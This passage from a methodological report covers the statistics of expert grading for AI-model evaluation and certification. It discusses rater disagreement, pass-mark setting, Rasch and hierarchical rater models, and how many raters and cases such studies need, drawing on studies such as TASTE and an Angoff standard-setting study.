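The line between serious and minor errors matters most when the claim is that serious errors are rare. Suppose two panels agree on which 8 of 200 answers contain errors. If one panel finds serious errors in two of those answers and the other finds them in six, their estimated rates of serious errors are 1% and 3%. A rubric can reduce this disagreement by defining a serious error by its consequences, for example as a step that would delay urgent treatment if a doctor followed it, and by including worked examples of both serious and minor errors.

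### Discussion and adjudication

Raters can also settle their differences by talking. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers graded research proposals written by an AI model. The rubric was mostly holistic, with an overall score from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers independently graded each set of three proposals and reported their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

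Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement improved only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. With about 60 comparisons after discussion, that rise could be due to chance.

Discussion can resolve some disagreements but not others. An AI model classified the recorded conversations and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion should be able to fix. It attributed another 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Disagreements of these two kinds can remain even when the researchers understand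 each other perfectly.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the other pair rather than with the partner they had just talked to. This is the right comparison, since partners may agree simply because one persuaded the other. Discussion can also reduce the effective number of raters. If six raters work in three pairs and partners' rater effects have a correlation of 0.5 after discussion, the design effect is 1.5, so the six count as four in the term B/n_r. If partners always converge, the six count as three. If all six discuss every case until they agree, the study effectively has one rater, and only a second panel working separately can show how much the result depends on the panel.

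Adjudication, in which another expert settles disagreements, has a similar effect on the data. It can correct oversights, as when a third physician resolved the largest differences in the Polish–English study, but the final grades no longer show the disagreement. Organisers should therefore keep the original grades and estimate the variance components from them. If adjudication improves the grades, the resulting standard error may be somewhat too large, but that is safer than assuming the rater variance is zero.

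### Keeping only the clear cases

The finished TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated expert agreement of 77%. Baig and colleagues reached this figure mainly by filtering the pairs. They kept those for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. Only 50 of the 135 proposals remained, and two of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs.

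The 77% also depends on details of the procedure. It comes from comparing the chosen researcher's preference with scores drawn from researchers in the other discussion pair, who may each have graded only one of the two proposals. Using only researchers who graded both gives 83%, but covers just 50 pairs. Changing which pairs were dropped to meet the limit on appearances gave figures from 70% to 82%.

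Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, because a test of judgement needs answers that experts broadly accept. But the result applies only to pairs with a clear winner, and researchers who grade an unfiltered set of proposals will agree much less often.

The same filter can change the verdict in certification. Suppose an AI model averages 4.4 on the 70% of cases where experts agree and 3.2 on the 30% where they don't. Its average over all cases is 4.04. Dropping the contested cases raises the average to 4.4 and shrinks the standard error, because the remaining grades vary less. A certificate based on the filtered cases should therefore state what share of cases the organisers removed and why.

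### Setting the pass mark

An average claim needs a pass mark, and experts disagree about that as well. In medical education, examiners often set it with the *Angoff method*. Each judge imagines a group of students who are only just competent and estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the average estimate over all judges and questions. If the judges' estimates average 80% for one question and 50% for another, the pass mark for a test of those two questions is 65%.

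In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten teachers apply the method to a 120-question examination. The teachers received two hours of training, the correct answers and the students' past grades, but did not discuss the questions as a group. Their average pass mark was 69.1%. Individual teachers' pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%, so a student who scored 70% would have passed under some teachers' marks and failed under others'.

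The variance of a single estimate split into three parts:

| Source | Variance (percentage points squared) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 58.94 | 18% |
| Judges | 52.64 | 16% |
| Question × judge, including the residual | 209.50 | 65% |

The generalizability coefficient was 0.74 with ten judges. A D study predicted 0.53 with four judges and 0.85 with 20, which might suggest that 20 judges would set a dependable pass mark. But the coefficient measures something else. Here the questions are the things being ranked, so the coefficient is

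G = 58.94 / (58.94 + 209.50/n_r)

G measures how consistently a panel would order the questions by difficulty for a borderline student. It does not include the judges' overall severity, 52.64. If one of the ten judges raised all their estimates by 20 points, G would stay the same but the pass mark would rise by 2 points. The dependability coefficient (0.69 here) includes severity, but it still depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty.

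The precision of the pass mark comes from its standard error:

Standard error = √(52.64/n_r + 209.50/(n_r × 120))

With ten judges, this is √(5.26 + 0.17), or 2.33 percentage points. Severity alone accounts for 2.29 of that. The question × judge component is four times as large as the judge component for a single estimate, but it almost disappears when averaged over 120 questions. The same formulas give these results for other panels:

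| Judges | G | Standard error of the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 0.85 | 1.6 points |
| 55 | 0.94 | 1.0 point |

Doubling the examination to 240 questions would leave the standard error with ten judges at 2.3.

To apply the method to an AI model's reasoning, experts could read each case and estimate the grade that barely acceptable reasoning would receive under the rubric. This is probably harder than estimating how many students will choose the right option. But it helps to use the same cases for the pass mark and the study, because an unusually hard set should lower both the experts' estimates and the AI model's grade.

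The verdict depends on the gap between the AI model's score and the pass mark, so the error in each matters. Suppose an AI model scores 75% with a standard error of 2.0, and a separate panel sets the pass mark at 69% with a standard error of 2.3. If the pass mark were exact, the score would be three standard errors above it. But the standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 2.3²), or about 3.0, so the score is only about two standard errors above the mark. A regulator can remove the error in the pass mark by fixing it at 69%, but the certificate then shows only that the AI model scored above 69%, not that competent experts in general would consider its reasoning good enough.

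The method used to set the pass mark can matter as much as the choice of judges. Kassab and colleagues also tried the Cohen method, which places the mark 60% of the way from the score expected by guessing to the score of a student at the 95th percentile. After an allowance for error in the students' scores, the pass mark was 68.2%, compared with 64.7% under the Angoff method, and 47 of the 73 students passed instead of 52. If the Cohen method were used for AI models, the pass mark would rise whenever stronger models joined the comparison, so a model could lose its certificate even if its reasoning were no worse.

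## Can statistical models correct for harsh, lenient and erratic raters?

The error formula counts a rater's harshness as random error, which only adding more raters can reduce. But if a rater is harsh on every case, a statistical model can estimate her harshness from the grades and subtract it. Researchers in educational testing have long used such corrections to compare essays marked by different people. The corrections can make raters' grades comparable, but they can't show whether the grades are right.

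### Five rater effects

A rater effect is a pattern of error that one rater brings to the grades. Suppose a panel's consensus grades for six answers are 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3. This invented table shows how four raters might depart from the consensus, with the answers in the order they graded them:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
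| Severity | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Centrality | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inconsistency | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Drift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The severe rater scores one point below the consensus wherever the scale allows. The central rater avoids the ends of the scale. The inconsistent rater scores sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no pattern. The drifting rater starts in line with the panel and becomes one point stricter after the third answer.

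The central and inconsistent raters both average 3.0, the same as the consensus, so comparing averages would not reveal either. The central rater is a particular problem for a claim that errors are rare, because that rater gave a 2 to the one answer that deserved a 1.

The fifth effect, halo, shows up only when raters grade several criteria. A well-written answer with a false step might deserve 2 for accuracy, 3 for logic, 4 for safety and 5 for clarity. A rater who lets a good overall impression influence every score might give it 4, 5, 5 and 5.

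*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) reports that researchers generally regard severity as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. It also describes raters who are harsh only in some situations, such as on one type of task. In the error formula, that harshness is part of the interaction between rater and case, which is included in the residual C.

Agreement statistics such as kappa give one number for a whole panel and can't identify which raters are harsh, lenient or erratic. *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects* (Wu, 2017) estimated the severity of each of 20 raters who marked 886 university entrance essays, although each essay had only two raters. The most severe and most lenient raters differed by more than a point on a scale from 0 to 8.

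### The many-facet Rasch model

Wu's analysis belongs to a family of statistical models that includes the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It predicts the odds that a rater will give an answer one grade and not the grade just below it:

log(probability of grade k / probability of grade k − 1) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold k

The threshold measures how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. All terms are in log-odds, so when the right-hand side is 0, the two grades are equally likely, and when it is 1, the higher grade is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one.

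Suppose the thresholds for grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the criterion has difficulty 0. The organisers know from answers that both raters have graded that the strict rater has a severity of +1.2 and the lenient rater −1.2. The strict rater gives answer P a 3, and the lenient rater gives answer Q a 4.

With a rater of average severity, the expected grade is 3 when an answer's quality is 0, and 4 when its quality is about 2.0. Adding each rater's severity to these values gives the adjusted quality:

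| Answer | Rater | Grade | Unadjusted quality | Severity | Adjusted quality | Expected grade from an average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Strict | 3 | 0.0 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Q | Lenient | 4 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

P now ranks above Q. For the strict rater, the log-odds of giving P a 4 instead of a 3 are 1.2 − 1.2 − 0 − 1 = −1, so a 4 is about a third as likely as a 3. For an average rater, the log-odds are 0.2, so a 4 is slightly more likely than a 3.

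One grade per answer is far too few to establish that P is better, because each adjusted quality has a standard error of about 1.4. But the raw grades were no better evidence that P is worse.

The equation can also allow for centrality if each rater has their own thresholds. For a rater whose thresholds are −6, −2, 2 and 6, a 3 is the most likely grade over a range of quality twice as wide as before. Inconsistency is harder to allow for because the standard equation treats all raters as equally consistent.

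Wu's data suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. She used another model to estimate how sharply each rater separated strong essays from weak ones. Four of the 20 raters scored above 15 on this measure, and nobody else scored above 4.5. These high values may be partly an artefact. When each essay has two grades, a model can fit the data well by treating one rater's grade as almost exactly right.

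Even so, Wu's warning seems sound. A rater who clearly separates good work from bad will often disagree with colleagues who give most work similar grades, so a supervisor who checks only for agreement might send the best rater for retraining.

### Why raters need shared cases

The equation depends only on the difference between quality and severity. If two groups of raters grade separate sets of answers, adding 1 to the severity of every rater in one group and 1 to the quality of every answer they graded leaves all the predictions unchanged. The grades therefore can't show whether those raters were strict or the answers they graded were poor.

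Raters avoid this problem if shared cases link them, directly or through other raters. The two designs below use four raters, 12 cases and 24 grades. In both, each case gets two grades and each rater grades six cases:

| Cases | Unlinked design | Linked design |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 1 and 2 |
| 4–6 | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 2 and 3 |
| 7–9 | Raters 3 and 4 | Raters 3 and 4 |
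| 10–12 | Raters 3 and 4 | Raters 4 and 1 |

In the unlinked design, raters 1 and 2 share no cases with raters 3 and 4. In the linked design, raters 1 and 3 never grade the same case, but rater 2 shares cases with both. If rater 1 is half a point stricter than rater 2, and rater 2 is a quarter of a point stricter than rater 3, then rater 1 is about three-quarters of a point stricter than rater 3.

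Another linked design with the same total of 24 grades has all four raters grade cases 1 to 4 and one rater grade each of the other eight. This allows a direct comparison of every pair of raters but leaves most cases with a single grade.

A link between two raters also needs enough shared cases to give a useful estimate of their difference in severity. If the residual variance C is 0.5, three shared cases give a standard error of √(2 × 0.5/3), or 0.58 of a point, which is probably larger than the difference itself. With 20 shared cases, the standard error falls to 0.22. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend collecting three to five grades per answer, but point out that repeated grades are not enough if separate groups of raters never grade the same answers.

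If all raters grade the cases in the same order and become stricter over the day, the later cases will look worse than they are. Giving each rater a different random order prevents this. Organisers can also occasionally include answers with previously agreed grades to check whether a rater's standard has changed.

### The hierarchical rater model

A more serious flaw in the standard Rasch approach is that it treats every grade as separate evidence about how capable the person or AI model is, even when several grades are for the same answer. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) argue in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that adding raters then appears to increase precision without limit, even though nobody has answered any more questions.

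In terms of the case variance A and the residual variance C, the mistake amounts to using (A + C)/(n_c n_r) as the error variance when it should be A/n_c + C/(n_c n_r). Suppose an AI model answers ten cases, A is 1.0, C is 0.5 and the raters' severities are known exactly:

| Raters per case | Correct standard error | Standard error if all grades count as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
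| 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A hundred raters can establish what experts think of the ten answers, but the AI model might still do much better or worse on the next ten cases. The standard error of 0.04 doesn't include this uncertainty.

Patz and colleagues fix the problem by splitting the process into two stages, with an *ideal rating* between them, which is the grade a perfectly consistent, unbiased rater would give the answer.

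In the first stage, the ideal rating depends on the ability of whoever wrote the answer and on the difficulty of the question. In the second stage, each rater tries to report the ideal rating. The probability of giving grade k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ideal rating − bias)² / (2 × spread²))

A negative bias means the rater is severe, and a large spread means the rater is inconsistent. Ten grades of one answer provide ten clues about one ideal rating, which is only one piece of evidence about ability. Even with unlimited raters, ability estimates can't be more precise than they would be if the ideal ratings were known.

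Patz and colleagues applied their approach to a mathematics test taken by 557 fifth-grade students in Florida. One rater had a bias of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72. By the formula, this rater had only about a 52% chance of giving the middle grade on a five-grade scale to an answer that deserved it. Another rater, with a bias of −0.07 and a spread of 0.43, had about an 87% chance.

The Florida data also show that extra raters can add little precision. For five students whose results the article reports in detail, the 95% interval for ability was 2.47 units wide on average with three questions and two grades per answer. With 11 questions it narrowed to 1.71, and tripling the grades per answer narrowed it only to 1.69. One student's interval widened from 1.26 to 1.50, perhaps because the additional raters disagreed about the work.

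In a simulated test with five questions and three raters, the Rasch model's intervals for the weakest and strongest students were much too narrow and missed their true abilities. The simulation favoured the hierarchical rater model, because Patz and colleagues had used that model to generate the data. But the hierarchical model also fitted the real Florida grades far better than the Rasch model did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

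Linacre replied to an earlier version of the work in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, arguing that the right approach depends on what raters are for. Each new rating adds information if raters are independent experts with their own perspectives, but not if they are meant to act as scoring machines that all return the same grade. He notes that in practice examiners tell raters both to use their expertise and to conform.

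Experts who grade AI reasoning are more like his independent experts, and their separate views are worth having. But Patz and colleagues are right that more opinions about the same cases can't replace new cases.

Linacre's second objection is about the ends of the scale. If an answer deserves the top grade, a lenient rater has no higher grade to give. Linacre says the hierarchical rater model ignores the impossible grades beyond the ends of the scale, so it makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are and severe raters look more severe. This could matter for AI models that usually get top marks.

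Another limitation is that the statistical model infers the ideal rating from the raters' own grades, so a rater's estimated spread depends partly on the other raters. One Florida rater had an estimated spread of 0.05, which is nearly perfect, when the data included two grades per answer. With six grades per answer, which brought in many more colleagues, the estimate rose to 0.37 because the consensus had changed, even though the rater's own grades were the same.

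Signal-detection versions of the hierarchical rater model, such as one DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson published in 2011, describe the second stage in more detail. Each rater perceives the quality of an answer with some noise and compares it with personal cut-offs between the grades. A rater with a very high cut-off for a 5 will almost never give one, even if she is average in other respects. Estimating separate cut-offs for every rater requires more grades from each, which makes these versions hard to use with a small panel of busy specialists.

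### Corrections applied to AI evaluations

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the Rasch approach on a dataset from OpenAI in which 15 trained raters graded summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly older AI models but also human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality on a seven-point scale.

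Agreement was modest. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.31 on coherence to 0.50 on accuracy, partly because most grades were near the top. One rater was stricter than most and tended to give middle scores.

The correction changed the ranking. T5 had the highest average grade of the AI models, followed by one trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the correction, two AI models trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead developers to choose the wrong AI model.

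Severity may have caused most of this change, but there are reasons to doubt it. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their severity should already have largely cancelled out of the ranking. A statistical model with no rater terms also moved one of the human-feedback models up from third to second place. And because a single analysis of all 19 sources didn't work, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model for each source. Like severities from unlinked groups, scores from separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

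Raters also differed substantially in severity in a larger study of teaching tasks. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks about teaching English as a second language. For a sample of the tasks, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated the authenticity of the task and the adequacy of its grading criteria from 1 to 5. Differences in severity accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings of authenticity and 33% for criteria. The practitioners were rating the benchmark, not AI reasoning, but these shares are close to the 30% to 48% that came from differences between raters in the Hong Kong infection control study.

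Edgell and colleagues' statistical model has a term for raters but none for tasks, so the remaining 67% to 73% combines real differences between tasks with every other kind of disagreement and noise. It therefore doesn't justify their inference that practitioners were responding to a shared sense of quality.

Rater severity affects the scores of single tasks more than the overall average. For authenticity, the severity variance was 0.158, so a task with three ratings would have an error of √(0.158/3), or 0.23 of a point, from severity alone. In the average over all 221 practitioners, severity contributes only about 0.03. Edgell and colleagues therefore put more trust in their averages than in the results for single tasks.

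How much raters differ in severity can also depend heavily on what they are judging. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), three trained people and two automated graders scored science teachers' comments on classroom videos. The variance in severity, in squared log-odds units, was 0.249 for whether a teacher had analysed the pupils' thinking and 6.343 for the more interpretive question of how the teacher in the video had responded to the pupils. The automated graders were the harshest and the most lenient, so human experts alone would have differed less. Both variances are rough estimates because there were only five graders.

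### What correction saves

In a fully crossed study of one AI model, where every rater grades every case, correcting for rater severity doesn't change the model's average score. Each rater's severity is measured relative to the panel's average, so the corrections add up to zero. For example, if three raters are 0.4 stricter, 0.1 stricter and 0.5 more lenient than the panel's average, these differences cancel out. The error term B/n_r also stays the same, because it reflects the chance that the whole panel is stricter or more lenient than experts in general.

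Correction helps when raters grade unequal numbers of cases. Suppose four raters divide 120 cases, with one grading 60 and the others 20 each, apart from some shared cases. The busiest rater's severity then counts three times as much in the average as each other rater's. With a rater variance B of 0.16, the standard error from severity is 0.23, the same as if three raters had divided the cases equally. A correction that gives the four raters equal weight lowers it to 0.20, plus a little for the error in estimating their severities.

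The correction helps more when a claim ranks two AI models and different raters graded each one. With two raters for each model and the same B, the standard error of the difference between the models is 0.40 from severity alone. If all four raters also grade 20 shared answers and C is 0.5, the correction reduces this to about 0.16. But having the same raters grade both AI models on the same cases would remove severity from the comparison without any statistical model. The correction also can't remove a rater's preference for one AI model's style.

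Simulations of human tests suggest similarly modest gains from statistical correction. *The impact of design decisions on measurement accuracy* (Casabianca and Wolfe, 2017) simulated 1,000 test takers and 100 raters. In some runs, a fifth of the raters were severe or inconsistent. Using the hierarchical rater model instead of raw scores raised the correlation between estimated and true ability by at most about 0.02. Increasing the number of questions from two to eight raised that correlation from about 0.80 to 0.93, while increasing the number of grades per answer from two to eight made almost no difference.

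Correlations understate how much severe raters can distort a claim about an AI model's average grade, because they don't change if every grade drops by the same amount. In the simulation with severe raters, the average rater was 0.23 of a point too strict, which could fail a model whose true average was just above the pass mark.

Adding a second grade per answer helps more than adding an eighth. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that rater effects substantially reduced the accuracy of ability estimates and that two grades per answer lessened the problem. The hierarchical rater model also consistently did better than a model without rater terms. However, the older *Two Methods for the Practical Analysis of Rating Data* (2003) reports that correcting for raters had not been very successful in practice, although relying on single grades had not been either.

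No severity correction removes disagreements about particular cases. If a cardiologist is strict about drug interactions and relaxed about everything else, correcting for her average severity makes her grades too high on most cases and leaves them too low on drug interactions. Those differences remain in C, and only collecting more grades reduces them.

Statistical corrections also cannot distinguish an erratic rater from a perceptive one. In the study of HIV drugs, the expert who objected to the answer about atorvastatin was probably right, although most colleagues had scored it highly. If that expert regularly noticed errors that colleagues missed, the hierarchical rater model would estimate a negative bias or a large spread and give the expert's objections less weight. Organisers should therefore read the reasons behind unusual grades before they discount or exclude a rater, especially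 if the certificate is about serious errors.

Leniency shared by the whole panel also can't be detected from the grades alone, because lowering every rater's severity and every answer's quality by the same amount fits the grades equally well. Organisers can compare the panel with an outside standard, such as a set of answers that other experts have already graded and discussed. But Wu notes that the choice of those experts is somewhat arbitrary, and they may miss the same problems as the panel.

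## How many raters and cases does a claim about average quality need?

Suppose an organisation wants to certify that an AI model's reasoning averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the case variance A is 0.50, the rater variance B is 0.10 and the residual variance C is 0.60. These numbers are invented, but B and C add up to 0.70, which is about the variance that raters and noise contributed when British clinicians graded the accuracy of diabetes advice.

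If every rater grades every case, the formula derived earlier, A/n_c + B/n_r + C/(n_c n_r), gives these results:

| Cases | Raters | Grades | Case term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | 0.0040 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.0010 | 0.0333 | 0.0004 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0012 | 0.15 |
| 105 | 20 | 2,100 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

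Raising the number of cases from 50 to 500 with the same three raters barely reduces the standard error, because the rater term stays at 0.0333. Even an unlimited number of cases would leave a standard error of 0.18. Having ten raters grade the original 50 cases gives a smaller standard error than having three raters grade 500, and it takes a third as many grades.

### How precise the average has to be

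The organisers have to limit two risks. They could certify an AI model whose true average is only 4.0, or they could turn away one that is comfortably better. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of the first mistake, and want an AI model with a true average of 4.25 to pass 80% of the time. (The pass mark of 4.0 counts as exact here, although a panel that set it would add error of its own.)

Keeping the first risk at 5% requires a measured average at least 1.645 standard errors above 4.0. For an AI model with a true average of 4.25 to reach that threshold 80% of the time, 4.25 must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. The gap of 0.25 between 4.0 and 4.25 must therefore be at least about 2.49 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.10.

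The last row of the table meets this requirement, with 20 raters who each grade the same 105 cases. At 15 to 20 minutes a grade, the 2,100 grades would take 525 to 700 hours of expert time.

The same 20 raters could reach the same precision with 220 grades, or 55 to 73 hours, if each graded 11 cases that no one else graded. The error variance would then be (A + C)/220 + B/20 = 0.005 + 0.005, which again gives a standard error of 0.10.

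The saving comes from grading new cases instead of grading the same answers repeatedly. With 20 grades per answer, the residual term is 0.0003, far smaller than necessary, while the case term is still 0.0048. The nested design's rater term is unchanged because the same 20 raters split the work equally.

Cases also cost money, and the nested design needs more than twice as many. If writing a case takes an hour and grading an answer takes 20 minutes, the totals for 20 raters are:

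| Raters per case | Cases | Grades | Standard error | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 2,100 | 0.10 | 805 |
| 2 | 160 | 320 | 0.10 | 267 |
| 1 | 220 | 220 | 0.10 | 293 |

Using two raters per case is the cheapest of the three designs. It also lets us separate A from C. With one rater per case, a low grade could mean poor reasoning or an unusual reaction from that rater, so we can estimate only the sum of A and C.

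Organisers can still calculate a valid standard error without overlap, provided they assign cases to raters at random. They treat each rater's average over 11 cases as one observation, divide the variance of the 20 averages by 20, and take the square root. But they can't separate A from C, which they need to do to choose the number of raters per case in the next study.

Grading 40 of the 220 cases a second time is enough to fix this, if the pairs of raters rotate so that shared cases link the whole panel. This adds only 40 grades to the study, and the double-graded cases would let us estimate C to within a factor of about two.

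### How many raters should grade each case?

The best number of raters per case, k, depends on the two variances that remain when the panel is fixed and on the two costs:

k = √( (C/A) × (cost of a case / cost of a grade) )

To derive the formula, suppose there are n cases and k raters grade each one. The error that depends on these choices is (A + C/k)/n, and the cost is n × (cost of a case + k × cost of a grade). Their product doesn't depend on n, and the formula gives the k that minimizes it. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for how many answers to collect per case.

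In the example, C/A is 1.2. If a case takes an hour to prepare and each grade takes 20 minutes, k is √(1.2 × 3), or about 1.9, so two raters should grade each case. If a case takes ten hours to prepare, perhaps because a specialist has to assemble a full patient record, k rises to 6. If the cases are ready-made and take five minutes to prepare, k falls to about 0.5, and one rater per case is best.

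Near the optimum, the number of raters per case has little effect on the total time. At an hour per case, the total is 293 hours with one rater per case, 267 with two, 280 with three and 303 with four. Organisers who want more overlap, to check how well experts agree, can get it for little extra time.

B doesn't appear in the formula because the formula takes the panel as given and assumes that each rater grades an equal share of the cases. Panel size is a separate decision, and often the more important one. If recruiting and training each rater takes four hours, the design with 20 raters and 160 cases takes 347 hours in total. A panel of 28 raters with 126 cases, still with two raters per case, would be slightly more precise and take 322 hours. Hiring more experts and giving each fewer cases to grade can therefore reduce the total hours, even with the extra recruiting and training.

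The formula's other assumptions are more likely to be wrong. It assumes that every grade takes the same time, but a rater who has just read a case may grade a second answer to it quickly. It also assumes that the model gives one answer per case and that the organisers already know the variances.

The value of B is the most doubtful. Differences between raters make up about 8% of the variance in this example, but they made up 30% to 48% in the Hong Kong infection control study. If a third of the total variance of 1.2 came from raters, B would be 0.40. The example study would then need 40 raters even with unlimited cases, and more with a finite number.

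### Comparing two AI models

A ranking claim can need fewer raters than a claim about an average, because hard cases and severe raters affect both AI models alike. How much this helps depends on how each variance splits into a part that the two AI models share and a part specific to each. Suppose the split is:

| | Shared by both AI models | Specific to each AI model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (A) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
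| Raters (B) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Residual (C) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With 50 cases and ten raters for each AI model, fully crossed, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different cases and different raters | 0.21 |
| Same cases, different raters | 0.17 |
| Different cases, same raters | 0.16 |
| Same cases and same raters | 0.12 |

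In the last design, only the parts specific to each AI model remain, so the error variance is 2 × (0.20/50 + 0.02/10 + 0.40/500), or 0.0136. In the first design, nothing cancels and the error variance is 0.0424, about three times as large.

Detecting a true difference of 0.25 at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before again requires a standard error of about 0.10. Ten raters could achieve this by each grading both AI models' answers to 20 cases, with no case shared between raters, which makes 200 cases and 400 grades. Two separate studies with 11 cases per rater would need 80 raters and 880 grades in total.

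These savings rely on the assumption that raters seldom favour one AI model over another, since that variance was only 0.02.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, measured such preferences in a task far from expert reasoning. Eight AI models chose emojis to convey the emotion in 290 Bangla sentences, and three fluent speakers rated every choice from 1 to 5. The differences between models were significant for 19 of the 28 pairs when the analysis treated the three raters as the only ones of interest, but for none when it treated them as a sample of possible raters.

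Their figures imply a variance of about 0.068 for raters' preferences between AI models. With three raters, the standard error of a difference between two models is then at least √(2 × 0.068/3), or about 0.21, however many sentences they rate. The best and worst models were only 0.34 apart. Removing one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and removing another moved it to last.

The raters disagreed partly about length. For each additional emoji, one rater's score rose by 0.33 points on average, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's did not rise. The AI models averaged between 2.6 and 4.95 emojis per sentence, so the outputs with the most emojis gained a lot from one rater and nothing from another. Experts could easily differ in the same way about long explanations.

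Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking AI models reliably, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.80, would take 27 raters, and that three raters could never be enough. They are right about three raters, but 27 looks optimistic. In their data, the AI models' averages differed by less than the raters' preferences alone would typically produce. The usual estimate of the variance between AI models would therefore be zero, and no number of raters can reliably rank AI models that don't differ. The models may still differ, though, because three raters are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

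### Why some researchers recommend more than ten raters per case

Some researchers have recently recommended far more than one or two raters per case. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of work at Google Research, says that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, with around 1,000 ratings in total. That advice rests on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between items and ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) had similarly concluded that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures.

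Both groups ran simulations based on real ratings, mostly of whether online comments were toxic or offensive. They simulated human responses to each item and two AI models meant to reproduce them. One model drew its responses from the same distribution as the humans, and the other from a slightly distorted version. The researchers then asked how much data it would take to show that the first model was closer to the humans.

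In these simulations the AI model predicts human ratings, whereas in certification it writes some reasoning and the ratings measure the quality of that reasoning. The two tasks can call for opposite designs, and the reason is clear from absolute error, one of the measures that Homan and colleagues used. It is the absolute difference between an AI model's average response to an item and the humans' average response.

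Suppose people's responses to an item have a standard deviation of 1, and one AI model is unbiased while another is 0.2 too high. With one response each from a person and an AI model, the two responses differ on average by about 1.13 for the unbiased model and 1.14 for the biased one. With 100 responses from each, the two averages differ by about 0.11 and 0.21, so the gap between the models is about nine times as large. For a fixed total number of responses, the noise in the overall result is roughly the same in both designs, so using few items with many responses each makes the better AI model much easier to identify.

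An average grade gains nothing of this kind, because an AI model's expected grade is the same whether one rater grades an answer or 100 do. With the example's values of A and C, and leaving rater severity aside, 1,000 grades give these standard errors:

| Cases | Grades per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.22 |

Pandita and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they scored AI models by how often each matched the humans' most common answer, the best design had one or two responses per item on four of their five real datasets. When they compared the full spread of responses using total variation (the sum of the differences between the shares of people choosing each answer), the best design had between 40 and 240 responses per item.

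Those best designs for total variation had few items. On the toxicity data, 1,000 responses at 120 per item cover about eight items, and on one set of tweets about jobs, 250 responses at 240 per item cover only one. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the distorted AI model is designed to be further from the humans and is not truly better on any item. Real AI models have their own strong and weak cases, so one that reasons better overall could do worse on a particular set of eight.

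The simulations also have no harsh or lenient raters, because both groups drew every response independently, as if each came from a new person. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that this fits a large pool in which nobody rates more than one item, and call it a limitation to address in later work. They estimate that with 1,000 items, detecting a difference in absolute error takes at least 25 raters per item. That estimate therefore applies to a crowd of many thousands, not to a panel of 25 specialists.

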